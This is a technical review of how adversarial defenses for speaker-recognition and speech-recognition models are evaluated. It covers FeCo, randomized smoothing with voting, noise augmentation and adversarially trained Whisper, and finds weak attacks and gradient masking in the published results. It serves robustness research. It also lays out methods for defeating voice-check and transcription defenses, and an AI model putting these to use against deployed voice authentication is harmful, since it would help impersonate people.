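| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% | 85.50% |
| Search for the quietest perturbation, no budget | 0% | 0% | 96.0% |
| FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs | 0.35% | 85.63% | 98.08% |

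The results for adversarial training alone look reliable. Attacks with more steps do more damage, the attack with real gradients does more damage than the one with estimated gradients, and the attack with no limit on perturbation size always succeeds. That last attack needed perturbations about 19 dB louder than it did against the ordinary network, or nearly nine times the amplitude.

FeCo lost 8 points when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, about twice the loss of adversarial training alone, which suggests that the attack had not converged. The 96.0% is stranger, because an attacker who could make the perturbation as loud as necessary still failed on 24 of 25 recordings. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a symptom of gradient masking.

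The cause is probably the attack's stopping rule. The attack keeps the quietest perturbation that fools the model by a small margin, and the next random draw can easily erase that margin. When Chen and colleagues required a larger margin, the attack succeeded almost every time, but the SNR fell to 15.61 dB, making the perturbation loud enough to hear.

FeCo's 98.08% against FAKEBOB is also weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks most often failed because the model was randomized. Random outputs disrupt the comparisons these attacks use to choose a search direction, so the attacks can fail even when harmful perturbations exist.

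Even so, FeCo stood out among the six transformations that Chen and colleagues combined with adversarial training. Against 100-step PGD, accuracy was 64.08% with rounded samples and 59.22% with added random noise. Two kinds of smoothing and a lower sampling rate each reduced accuracy to about 44%, roughly ten points below adversarial training alone.

### Tuning the attack until it stopped gaining

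An attack has converged when more computation no longer makes it more successful. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to test for convergence, and trying other step sizes. For a randomized defense, evaluators also need to check that increasing the number of draws doesn't make the attack more successful. Chen and colleagues ran all these checks on 1,000 randomly chosen test recordings because the full set would have taken too long.

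They first varied the number of draws per step from 1 to 300. FeCo's accuracy kept falling until about 275 draws, while the random-noise defense's accuracy leveled off at 50. The 50 draws in the first round were therefore enough to test the random-noise defense but far too few to test FeCo, so comparing them at 50 overstated FeCo's robustness.

Leaving out the averaging altogether is worse. Chen and colleagues say that *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) did this, using BPDA to handle a non-differentiable defense but not properly accounting for the randomness of added noise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise without adversarial training became ineffective once the attack used EOT.

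Next they varied the number of steps, up to 200, and found almost no change after 100. Finally they reduced the step size from $\epsilon/5$, and the attack worked best at $\epsilon/20$ against FeCo and at $\epsilon/40$ against adversarial training alone.

| Defense | First test | Tuned attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.83% | 47.0% | 6.83 |
| Adversarial training with FeCo | 85.50% | 60.62% | 24.88 |
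| FeCo's advantage in points | 31.67 | 13.62 | 18.05 |

More than half of FeCo's advantage disappeared. The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but with 1,000 recordings the standard error is only about 1.6 points, so a fall of nearly 25 points is too large to be due to chance.

The first attack followed noisy gradients with large steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that smaller steps help because the attack swings back and forth less, and a rough calculation fits that. Suppose that, for one audio sample, the best position is the upper edge of the budget and the averaged gradient has the right sign 70% of the time. With steps of $\epsilon/5$, wrong steps keep moving the sample away from the edge, and it settles on average $0.15\epsilon$ short. With steps of $\epsilon/20$, it settles about $0.04\epsilon$ short. Steps of $\epsilon/100$ are too small, because 100 steps, 70 right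 and 30 wrong, move the sample only $0.4\epsilon$ toward the edge.

Chen and colleagues checked the number of draws and steps at a step size of $\epsilon/5$, before reducing it to $\epsilon/20$. At the smaller size, the same 100 steps cover only a quarter of the distance, so the earlier plateau may no longer hold. Running 200 or 400 steps at the final step size would show whether it does. The same concern applies to adversarial training alone, where the final step size was even smaller, so both 47.0% and 60.62% could fall further.

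### Why 13.62 points remained

The remaining difference is too large to be sampling error, since its standard error would be about 2.2 points if the two accuracies were independent. Either the combined defense is more robust, or the attack on it is still weaker than the attack on the other defense.

Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that the robustness is real. They argue that FeCo acts as data augmentation, because the network trains on a differently compressed version of every recording in each pass through the data. The rise in clean accuracy from 95.67% to 97.81% supports this explanation, since hiding gradients would not be expected to improve accuracy on clean speech. Averaging similar frames may also cancel part of the perturbation before it reaches the network.

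The attack on FeCo may be weak because FeCo uses k-means. Chen and colleagues classify FeCo as differentiable in the loose sense that a framework such as PyTorch can return a gradient for it. The averages have a gradient, but the assignment of frames to groups is a discrete choice and has none.

In an invented example, three frames have one feature each, with values 0, 4.4 and 9, and k-means sorts them into two groups starting from the centers 0 and 9. The middle frame is closer to 0, so the group averages are 2.2 and 9. Based on the gradient, raising the middle frame by 0.2 should raise the first average by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. But at 4.6 the frame is closer to 9 and joins the other group, so the averages become 0 and 6.8.

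Averaging over more random draws doesn't fix this, because every gradient in the average misses the jumps. A tester could instead use BPDA, with soft k-means as the stand-in, so that every frame belongs partly to every group. This attack would help to show whether the jumps are common enough within the budget to matter, which is an open question.

An easier experiment is to make the defense deterministic. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, fixed the random numbers in three image defenses and attacked them again. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% with fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic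 parts.

For FeCo, a tester would keep the trained network, fix the starting centers for each recording, and run PGD with a single draw per step. If accuracy stayed near 60%, the training or the averaging of frames would explain FeCo's advantage. If it dropped toward 47%, the advantage would depend on the randomness, and the first explanation to check would be the noise that randomness adds to gradients.

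Randomness also lets an attacker who fails submit the same recording again and get a new draw. Lucas and colleagues give the chance that a model stays right $N$ times in a row as $p^N$, where $p$ is its probability of being right on each draw. At $p = 0.9$ and ten attempts, that is 35%. FeCo's 60.62% does not correspond to a whole number of recordings out of 1,000, so it is presumably an average over several draws. It measures what happens on one attempt, which makes it a poor guide to how FeCo performs against an attacker who can keep trying.

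### The cost of 27,500 queries

The tuned attack on FeCo uses 275 draws at each of 100 steps, or 27,500 queries to the model per recording. An attack on a model defended only by adversarial training needs one draw per step, or 100 queries. Chen and colleagues describe this as an increase of two orders of magnitude in the computation an attack requires.

The number is correct, but the word "query" can mislead because a white-box attacker has the weights and runs these computations on their own machine. A limit on login attempts would not slow them down. If one computation took 10 milliseconds, the attack would take under five minutes per recording instead of one second, and less if the 275 draws ran in parallel. That would considerably slow a researcher testing thousands of recordings but hardly deter someone who wants to get past one voice check.

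The figure of 27,500 is the effort at which this particular attack stopped improving. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate or finds a better gradient can use less. The defender also needs more computation, because ten PGD steps with ten draws each require 100 gradient computations per training batch, compared with ten for ordinary adversarial training.

### Kenansville and the limits of an L-infinity claim

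Unlike PGD, which adds a small, carefully chosen signal, the Kenansville attack removes part of the recording. It splits the recording into components using singular spectrum analysis, a signal-processing method, and rebuilds it from only some of them. A binary search then looks for the smallest removal that still changes the model's prediction. The attack needs only that prediction, not the model's gradients or scores.

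The attack reduced the accuracy of both the adversarially trained AudioNet and the ordinary network to 0.03%, which is one recording out of 2,887.

The 47.0% from the tuning still stands, because it refers only to perturbations that change no sample by more than 0.002, and Kenansville exceeds that limit. In the earlier tests on ivector-PLDA, Kenansville's SNR averaged 8.73 dB, against about 31 dB for PGD. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, an SNR of 8.73 dB means a typical change of about 0.018 per sample, nine times the limit.

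The result still matters to anyone deploying the model, because someone trying to fool a voice check has no reason to keep the change to each sample within a bound if the altered recording still serves their purpose. Developers who assume that an adversarially trained model is hard to fool would be wrong about an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model on Kenansville recordings, it gained no robustness against the attack and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy. They suggest that these recordings are too close to the point where the model's answer changes to serve as the worst-case examples that adversarial training needs, and that their heavy distortion hurts performance on normal speech.

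With FeCo added, accuracy under Kenansville rose to 39.94%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the random-noise defense scored 39.80% despite being far weaker than FeCo against PGD. Both defenses randomize the model's answers, so the attack's binary search may settle on a removal that worked once by luck and fails on the next draw. A fairer test would accept a removal only if it fooled the model in most of, say, twenty draws.

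### Compression that BPDA could and could not get through

Chen and colleagues did not combine speech compression with adversarial training because they could not get useful gradients through the compression. They concluded this from tests on the undefended ivector-PLDA recognizer, in which they placed seven kinds of compression in front of the model and attacked it with BPDA, treating the compression as the identity function when computing gradients.

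The outcome depended on how the compression format allocates bits. Variable-bit-rate compression uses more bits for passages that need them, and BPDA bypassed both the AAC and MP3 versions. Compared with an attack that ignored the compression, the search for the quietest perturbation lowered accuracy by a further 70.1 percentage points for AAC and 59.8 for MP3, with perturbations at most 4.1 dB louder.

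On all five constant-bit-rate compression formats, fixed-budget attacks that used BPDA were no more effective than those that ignored the compression. The attack without a budget succeeded against constant-bit-rate AAC and MP3, but its perturbations were 20 dB louder for AAC and 18 dB louder for MP3 than without compression. These increases are close to the extra 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner needed for MP3 on DeepSpeech.

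An adaptive attack is poor if it does no better than one that ignores the defense. Chen and colleagues explained such a result by measuring how much each compression format changes the waveform. Variable-rate compression returned something close to its input, as the identity stand-in assumes, but constant-rate compression did not, partly because its output was no longer aligned in time with the original.

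Even a tiny misalignment can make the gradient misleading. At 16,000 samples per second, a 1,000 Hz tone repeats every 16 samples, so a shift of 8 samples, or half a millisecond, turns every peak into a trough. The identity then applies each gradient value to the wrong sample and, at that frequency, pushes the audio in exactly the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues proposed aligning the two waveforms before using the gradient, or finding a closer approximation than the identity, but left both for later work.

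A tester who used only FAKEBOB would have judged variable-rate AAC safer than constant-rate AAC, the opposite of the conclusion from BPDA alone. When FAKEBOB queried the complete system, accuracy was 53.3 points lower with constant-rate AAC and 16.9 points lower with constant-rate MP3 than under FAKEBOB attacks that ignored the compression. But querying the complete system made FAKEBOB less effective against variable-rate compression, probably because the changing bit rate made its gradient estimates unreliable.

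### Who has tested the claim since

No other group appears to have published an attack on adversarial training combined with FeCo, so only the people who made the claim have tested it. Their tests were better than most and lowered their own headline result by 25 points, but they did not try attacks on k-means or the smaller step size, which could lower the result further.

The result also covers only AudioNet, a design from 2018. Newer speaker encoders are no safer without a defense. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) measures the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. PGD raised it from 0.25% to 43.48% for one undefended encoder and from 6.38% to 41.66% for another. On the second encoder, a single gradient step raised it slightly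 more, to 43.16%, so the PGD attack was probably not at full strength. It is unknown whether FeCo would help such encoders.

An outside tester could start from published material. The SpeakerGuard project page offers the perturbed recordings from the adaptive attacks, and the code includes the attacks, defenses and training scripts. The pretrained models in the download are ivector-PLDA and a similar system, so a tester would first have to train AudioNet with FeCo.

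Evaluators should also change the attack settings. In their instructions for *SpeakerGuard*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues give a sample attack on FeCo with five steps and five draws per step, and warn that it may be too weak. This sample attack computes 25 gradients per recording, about a thousandth as many as the tuned attack.

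## Speech recognizers trained and run with random noise

Chen and colleagues needed 50 noise draws per step to test a defense that adds random noise to a speaker recognizer's input. Both the defense and the test are more complicated for a speech recognizer, because it returns a sentence instead of one name, and that sentence can change slightly with each draw.

The defense comes from image classification, where researchers call it randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), one interpretation is that the large random noise drowns out the small adversarial perturbation. Olivier and Raj adapted the method to speech in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021),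 a year before their comparison of recognizers. Their main system adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every audio sample, transcribes several noisy copies with a recognizer trained on noisy speech, and takes a vote over the transcripts.

The training is necessary because the noise is loud. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and speech at a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the SNR is 14 dB. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, measured the harm on two recognizers. This noise raised the clean WER of DeepSpeech 2, which has convolutional and recurrent layers, from 10.9% to 20.9%, and that of a newer Transformer model called Espresso from 4.4% to 11.9%. After training with noise, the figures were 14.7% and 5.6%. At $\sigma = 0.1$, both recognizers had a WER of at least 70%. (One passage in Olivier and Raj's paper gives $\sigma$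 as 0.1 and 0.2, but its tables give 0.01 and 0.02, which are almost certainly the correct values.)

### Voting on word sequences

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the system can run it on several noisy copies of an image and pick the most common label. Long transcripts rarely match in full, so a vote on whole transcripts may produce only ties. Voting word by word also fails, because one missing or extra word shifts every word after it.

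Suppose three noisy copies of "call my sister back" give "call my system back", "call sister back" and "please call my sister back". The second words are "my", "sister" and "call", a three-way tie. Aligning the sentences first solves the problem:

| Transcript | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (none) | call | my | system | back |
| Second | (none) | call | (none) | sister | back |
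| Third | please | call | my | sister | back |
| Winner | (none) | call | my | sister | back |

The vote recovers the correct sentence even though each of the three transcripts has an error. Olivier and Raj used an existing voting method called ROVER, which takes the first transcript as a base and merges the others into it one at a time, each time choosing the alignment with the fewest substitutions, insertions and deletions. ROVER then picks the most frequent word in each slot. They also tried weighting the votes by the recognizer's confidence in each word, but it didn't help.

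### What the guarantee covers

Randomized smoothing attracts interest because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented. For a choice between two classes, let $p > 1/2$ be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the more common label. The smoothed system keeps that label under every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

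Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Olivier and Raj turn transcription into a choice between two classes. They fix a sentence and a threshold, say a WER of 20%, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy of the audio stays within that distance of the sentence. If it does so with probability $p$, the formula gives a perturbation radius within which it will still do so more than half the time. The sentence is the system's own voted transcript, so the guarantee covers whether the output is stable, not whether it is correct.

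The radius is also small. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, it is 0.023 for the entire recording. In a three-second clip of 48,000 samples, that allows an evenly spread perturbation of about 0.0001 per sample, or an SNR of 53 dB for speech at a level of 0.05. Estimating $p$ more precisely helps little. If all of 100,000 noisy copies passed, the formula would cover perturbations down to an SNR of about 49 dB, at 99.9% confidence, but the attacks in the paper start at 35 dB.

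Olivier and Raj did not compute any certificates, because useful ones need tens of thousands of runs of the recognizer per sentence, which was too much for their one graphics card. The evidence for their defense therefore comes from testing it against attacks.

### DeepSpeech 2 under attack

They attacked DeepSpeech 2 with untargeted PGD at several SNRs and with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack (C&W). The PGD columns give the WER against the true transcript. The last two columns, for C&W, give the WER against the attacker's sentence and the SNR the attack needed. A low WER against the attacker's sentence means the attack succeeded.

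| System | Clean | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | C&W, target WER | C&W, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 3% | 16 dB |
| Noise training, $\sigma = 0.01$, vote | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 8% | 14 dB |
| Noise training, $\sigma = 0.02$, vote | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 6% | 8 dB |

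Olivier and Raj claimed that their strongest defense withstands attacks with inaudible noise and that only very high distortion breaks it. For targeted attacks, the table supports this. The attacker still got nearly the whole chosen sentence, but with $\sigma = 0.01$ the perturbation had to be 13 dB louder than without a defense, or about 4.5 times the amplitude. Doubling the defense's random noise required another 6 dB, or twice the amplitude, so the required perturbation seems to grow in proportion to the noise.

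The claim is too generous for untargeted attacks. At 35 dB, a perturbation that the same researchers later classed as roughly imperceptible raised the WER of the system with $\sigma = 0.01$ from 9% to 31%. That is half the undefended WER, but few people would call a recognizer robust if it gets almost a third of the words wrong. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.02 did not lower the WER at 35, 30 or 25 dB, and it increased the WER on clean speech by 5 percentage points.

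### Sixteen draws per step

Olivier and Raj argue in an appendix that an unmodified attack flatters a randomized defense, because noisy gradients weaken the attack. They therefore used EOT with 16 draws per step in all the results above, and they ran PGD both ways for comparison:

| PGD attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without averaging | 29% | 39% | 54% | 66% | 90% | 100% |
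| With 16 gradients averaged | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% | 100% |

Averaging added as many as 7 points. The appendix describes the system in this comparison as the trained defense, but the second row is identical to the paper's results for an untrained version with $\sigma = 0.01$, so it is unclear which version was attacked.

Olivier and Raj conclude that their results reflect real robustness and not obfuscated gradients, but their comparison doesn't establish this. It shows that some obfuscation was present and that 16 draws removed part of it. They describe no test with 32 or 64 draws, so how much remains is unknown. In the earlier example of a noisy gradient, 16 draws would give the correct sign 66% of the time, compared with 76% for 50 draws. Their conclusion does have some support, because the WER rises steadily with the budget and reaches 100%, as it should when gradients are usable.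 I would be surprised if more draws raised the defended system's WER to the undefended system's 63% at 35 dB, but they seem likely to raise it by a few points.

The paper describes no attack on the vote itself. ROVER's alignment has no useful derivative, so the attack used gradients from the recognizer alone, and the vote ran only when the results were scored. This could matter because a vote corrects errors that differ between copies. Suppose 15 transcripts each have a 30% chance of containing the right word in some slot. The right word wins at least 96% of the time if the wrong words are all different, but only 5% of the time if they are all the same. Untargeted PGD does not optimize for matching errors, so an attack on the vote should push all the noisy copies toward one wrong sentence.

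The vote added little robustness for such an attack to remove. Without it, the trained system with $\sigma = 0.01$ had a WER of 30%, 46%, 57% and 82% at the four PGD budgets in the table, within 3 points of the results with voting. The vote mainly helped on clean speech, where it lowered the WER from 11% to 9%. It also helped the targeted attacker, lowering the WER against the attacker's sentence from 11% to 8% at the same SNR. Voting reinforces whatever most of the transcripts agree on, which is the attacker's sentence when a targeted attack succeeds.

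### A one-step attack that beat PGD

Żelasko and colleagues had tested noise earlier in 2021, without a vote and with weaker attacks. Their PGD took 7 steps toward a random target phrase, and they describe no averaging over noise draws. On DeepSpeech 2 with noise in training and at inference, their targeted attack had a WER of 86.7% against the attacker's sentence, which suggests a strong defense. Olivier and Raj averaged gradients and got 11% without the vote, using the same $\sigma$ and architecture. The two attacks also had different loudness limits, so averaging may explain only part of the gap.

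The Espresso results show a clearer warning sign. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and no defense, a single gradient step gave a WER of 65.3% but PGD gave only 22.6%, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking. Żelasko and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training technique that replaces fully certain target labels with slightly uncertain ones, and retrained Espresso without it. The order reversed, with 22.2% for the single step and 58.6% for PGD. They concluded that label smoothing had made the model more robust to PGD. A better explanation is that it had made the gradients less useful to PGD, since one larger step within the same budget raised the original model's WER far more.

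This undermines the result for noise on Espresso. With noise in training and at inference, the WER under PGD fell from 22.6% to 15.9%, but 22.6% was already far below the WER under the single-step attack.

### Attacks that rank recognizers differently

In a 2022 comparison, Olivier and Raj found the same kind of problem in seven undefended recognizers. Two use LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and two use Transformers. Within each pair, one model is an encoder-decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece, and the other is its encoder alone, trained with CTC loss. The other three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, whose encoder first learns from speech without transcripts.

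| Recognizer | C&W success rate | C&W, SNR | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM encoder | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer encoder | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (three versions) | 100% | 32 to 35 dB | 11.1% to 16.6% |

The LSTM models are more robust than the Transformers when judged by C&W, but less robust when judged by PGD. The PGD result must be misleading for the Transformer encoder-decoder. For every recording, C&W found a perturbation that replaced the whole sentence, at an average of 37 dB, and such a perturbation is also an untargeted success. An untargeted attack allowed to be louder than that should do at least as much damage, so if PGD did less, its search failed. Olivier and Raj suggest that the greater depth of encoder-decoders obfuscates their gradients,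 and that the C&W objective is less affected by this. They had no good explanation for why C&W had difficulty with the LSTM models.

Each attack used the same settings on every model except for the budget, with 100 steps for PGD and 5,000 for C&W. When an attack failed, the model may have resisted it, or the attack's default settings may have been poorly suited to that model.

All seven models would have looked fairly robust if tested only with the genetic attack, which evolves a population of perturbations without using gradients. It added only 8 to 20 points of WER at an average SNR of 20 dB. Its designers had tested it on a dataset with ten possible labels, and changing one of those is much easier than changing a full English sentence. Kenansville, the attack that defeated AudioNet almost every time, had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB, and below that a listener could easily hear the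 damage. Olivier and Raj suspect that Kenansville works best on recordings that are already hard to transcribe.

In their last misleading case, the attacker computed a perturbation on the public wav2vec 2.0 encoder, without a transcript, by pushing the encoder's output away from its clean value. At 20 dB this gave a WER of 96.4% on one recognizer built from that encoder and 9.95% on the larger wav2vec 2.0 model. The larger model did better because it does not share the encoder that the attacker used. It is not robust, since C&W fooled it every time at 32 dB.

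### Noise in training only

Noise at inference lowers accuracy and increases computing time, so it would be convenient if ordinary noise augmentation, which many developers use anyway, also gave some protection. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognizers on 100 hours of audiobooks in three ways: with no augmentation, with speed changes of 5% either way, and with speed changes, background noise and reverberation together. They made 300 targeted C&W perturbations for each trained model.

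The table compares no augmentation with the full set. The loudness column shows how far the perturbation's peak was below the peak of the speech.

| Recognizer | WER on noisy speech | Attack success rate | Loudness below speech | Steps to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB | 454 → 479 |
| seq2seq 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB | 107 → 186 |
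| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB | 19 → 20 |
| wav2vec | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB | 155 → 158 |

Only the first recognizer had a sizable drop in attack success. The drop of 14 points is about 4.5 standard errors, so the random choice of recordings doesn't explain it. The 2.3-point drop for seq2seq 2 could be chance, although the attack needed a perturbation about 1.6 times as large. The full augmentation had almost no effect for the Transformer and wav2vec models. With speed changes alone, the attack on wav2vec used perturbations nearly 6 dB louder, but this effect disappeared when noise and reverberation were added. Only one model was trained per condition, so the effect may be specific to that training run.

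The two seq2seq models, which improved most on noisy speech, also improved most under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that image defenses that merely hid their gradients did no better in Gaussian noise, so testing a defense in random noise works as a sanity check. Passing this check is weaker evidence for a model trained on noise, but it makes it more plausible that the seq2seq models really improved.

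Pizzi and colleagues adapted the attack in the most important way, by computing the perturbations separately for each trained model. The sample page for a revised version of the study, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, confirms this. The attack did not need to average over random noise, because these models add none at inference. But the researchers kept the default settings of Olivier and Raj's software, with a cap of 3,000 steps, and did not tune them to each model.

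That matters most for seq2seq 1, the source of the headline gain. C&W failed on almost 12% of its recordings before any augmentation, and this recognizer is a recurrent encoder-decoder, the type on which C&W had also done worst in 2022. The augmentation may therefore have only made an already weak attack weaker. Running C&W for 5,000 or 10,000 steps with a larger starting budget, and adding untargeted PGD, would help show whether this happened.

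A failed targeted attack can also ruin the transcript. In one sample, the attacker wanted "yes my dear Watson I have solved the mystery" and the noise-trained model returned "yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements", but the speaker had said neither. The success rate counts this as a failed attack, so the 26% of attacks that failed on seq2seq 1 cannot be assumed to have left correct transcripts. Pizzi and colleagues recommend using noise augmentation routinely, which is reasonable given its small overhead and its benefits in ordinary noise, but their results are a poor reason to rely on it for security.

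No re-test of the voting recognizer or these noise-trained models appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent result is for a different voting defense, PVP Vote. Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on Whisper-small by changing speech features and converting them back into sound, and the same audio remained effective against Whisper-large defended by PVP Vote.

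## Adversarially trained Whisper models and transferred attacks

Liao and colleagues also ran their perturbed audio through four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small. In June 2026 they reported that every trained version kept its WER below 10% under PGD but had a WER of 67% or more under their new attack. They computed every attack on an undefended Whisper-small, not on the trained versions, so the results don't show that adversarial training is either a nearly complete defense or useless.

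### Four training methods and three cited papers

The four methods go by the names CE-AT, DT-AT, DMW and TI, and Liao and colleagues cite three papers for them.

Cross-entropy adversarial training (CE-AT) applies the method of Mądry and colleagues to transcripts. Whisper writes its output in short pieces of text called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The training loss, cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that Whisper gave to the correct ones:

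$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Dynamic margin weighting (DMW) appears to come from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which is about classifiers. The method gives more weight to training examples that the model is close to getting wrong. It measures this by a margin, such as the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. An example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 has a margin of 0.05, so it gets more weight than one with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.04. A transcript has a margin for every token, and Liao and colleagues do not explain how they combined these margins.

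The other two training methods are harder to trace. The paper cited for translation-invariant (TI) training, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), proposes an attack, not a training method. The attack optimizes one perturbation over many shifted copies of an image, which makes the perturbation depend less on the particular model the attacker has. Presumably Liao and colleagues trained Whisper on perturbations of this kind. None of the three papers seems to describe decoding trajectory adversarial training (DT-AT).

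More importantly, Liao and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget used in training, so readers can't tell whether the test perturbations were within the range the models were trained to resist.

### The LibriSpeech results

The main test used 999 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The table gives the WER.

| Attack, computed on the original model | Original | CE-AT | DT-AT | DMW | TI |
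|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70% | 5.86% | 5.81% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13% | 9.61% | 9.80% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.98% | 16.86% | 16.85% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91% | 34.48% | 39.14% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 9.38% | 8.71% | 9.26% | 9.38% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.09% | 5.94% | 6.04% |
| New feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23% | 70.61% | 70.63% |

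MI-FGSM is PGD with momentum, so each step follows the gradients of earlier steps as well as the current one. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby points to correct each gradient. Both changes are meant to make perturbations transfer better, and they did. With the same bound of 0.02, momentum nearly doubled the WER of the CE-AT model, from 8.69% under plain PGD to 16.20%, and VMI-FGSM raised it to 30.29%. The low WER under plain PGD is therefore due as much to that attack's poor transfer as to the model's robustness.

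Muting Whisper, an extreme case of an attack fitted to one model, puts the same 0.64-second sound in front of every recording to stop Whisper from transcribing it. It was the strongest attack on the original model but the weakest on all four adversarially trained models. A new sound computed on an adversarially trained model might work much better, but Liao and colleagues did not try one.

Their tuning procedure may have made this worse. For each attack, they kept the settings that did the most damage to the undefended model, as long as three automatic speech-quality scores stayed above a minimum. This is fair to a black-box attacker, who can't tune on the target, but it favors perturbations that fit the undefended model closely.

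The PGD baseline also looks weak on the undefended model. In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper-small with PGD on 500 recordings from the same test set. They got a WER of 75.23% with $\epsilon = 0.002$, a tenth of the bound that Liao and colleagues used, and 85.83% with $\epsilon = 0.0035$. Their scoring should, if anything, have lowered these numbers, because they cut each transcript to the length of the correct one and capped WER at 100%. The reason for the difference is unclear, since Liao and colleagues took 50 steps of $\epsilon/25$, which is enough to reach the edge of the bound.

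The Mandarin results follow the same pattern. Liao and colleagues computed those attacks on a Whisper-small fine-tuned for Mandarin and counted wrong characters instead of words. PGD caused an error rate of 69.01% on the undefended model and 15.08% on the CE-AT version, against 66.57% for the new attack on that version. (Some of the other Mandarin figures need checking. With the AudioPure defense, the error rate is 27.67% on clean speech but 5.96% under Muting Whisper, and an attack should not improve transcripts by 22 points.)

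### How a vulnerable model can pass a transfer test

For a small perturbation, a little calculus is enough to show the problem. Write $g_b$ for the gradient of the loss on the original model, often called the base model, and $g_t$ for the gradient on the trained one. An attacker who holds only the base model moves every sample by $\epsilon$ in the direction of $g_b$'s sign. The trained model's loss then rises by about

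$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\text{sgn}(g_{b,i})$$

An attacker who holds the trained model can raise it by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}|$$

Suppose a recording has two samples, with $g_b = (2, 1)$ and $g_t = (3, -3)$. The transferred attack raises both samples by $\epsilon$, and the effects on the loss cancel. The direct attack raises the first sample and lowers the second, which increases the loss by $6\epsilon$. Training can thus make transferred attacks harmless by changing the gradient's direction without making it smaller.

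In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to compare two kinds of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training reduces the sum of absolute values. Base-model training computes its perturbations on the frozen base model, so it reduces only the sum that a transferred attack exploits. They prefer base-model training for companies that fine-tune a public recognizer and keep the result private, since an outsider would have only the public model.

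### White-box tests of Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0

Nafez and colleagues then ran the experiment missing from the June study, but on different models. They fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on about 30 hours of speech per language and attacked each trained model using its own gradients. They tested the two kinds of training just described and their own method, TransferBreaker, which randomly chooses between base-model perturbations and perturbations that combine both models' gradients. TransferBreaker also uses a penalty to keep the encoder's output for perturbed audio close to the base model's output for the clean recording.

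Each cell gives the WER under perturbations transferred from the base model, followed by the WER under a white-box attack.

| Model and language | Standard adversarial training | Base-model training | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 44.0% → 57.0% | 22.4% → 65.8% | 24.2% → 57.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 33.7% → 54.1% | 24.0% → 61.9% | 24.8% → 54.5% |
| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 42.9% → 57.8% | 19.6% → 64.7% | 21.7% → 58.3% |
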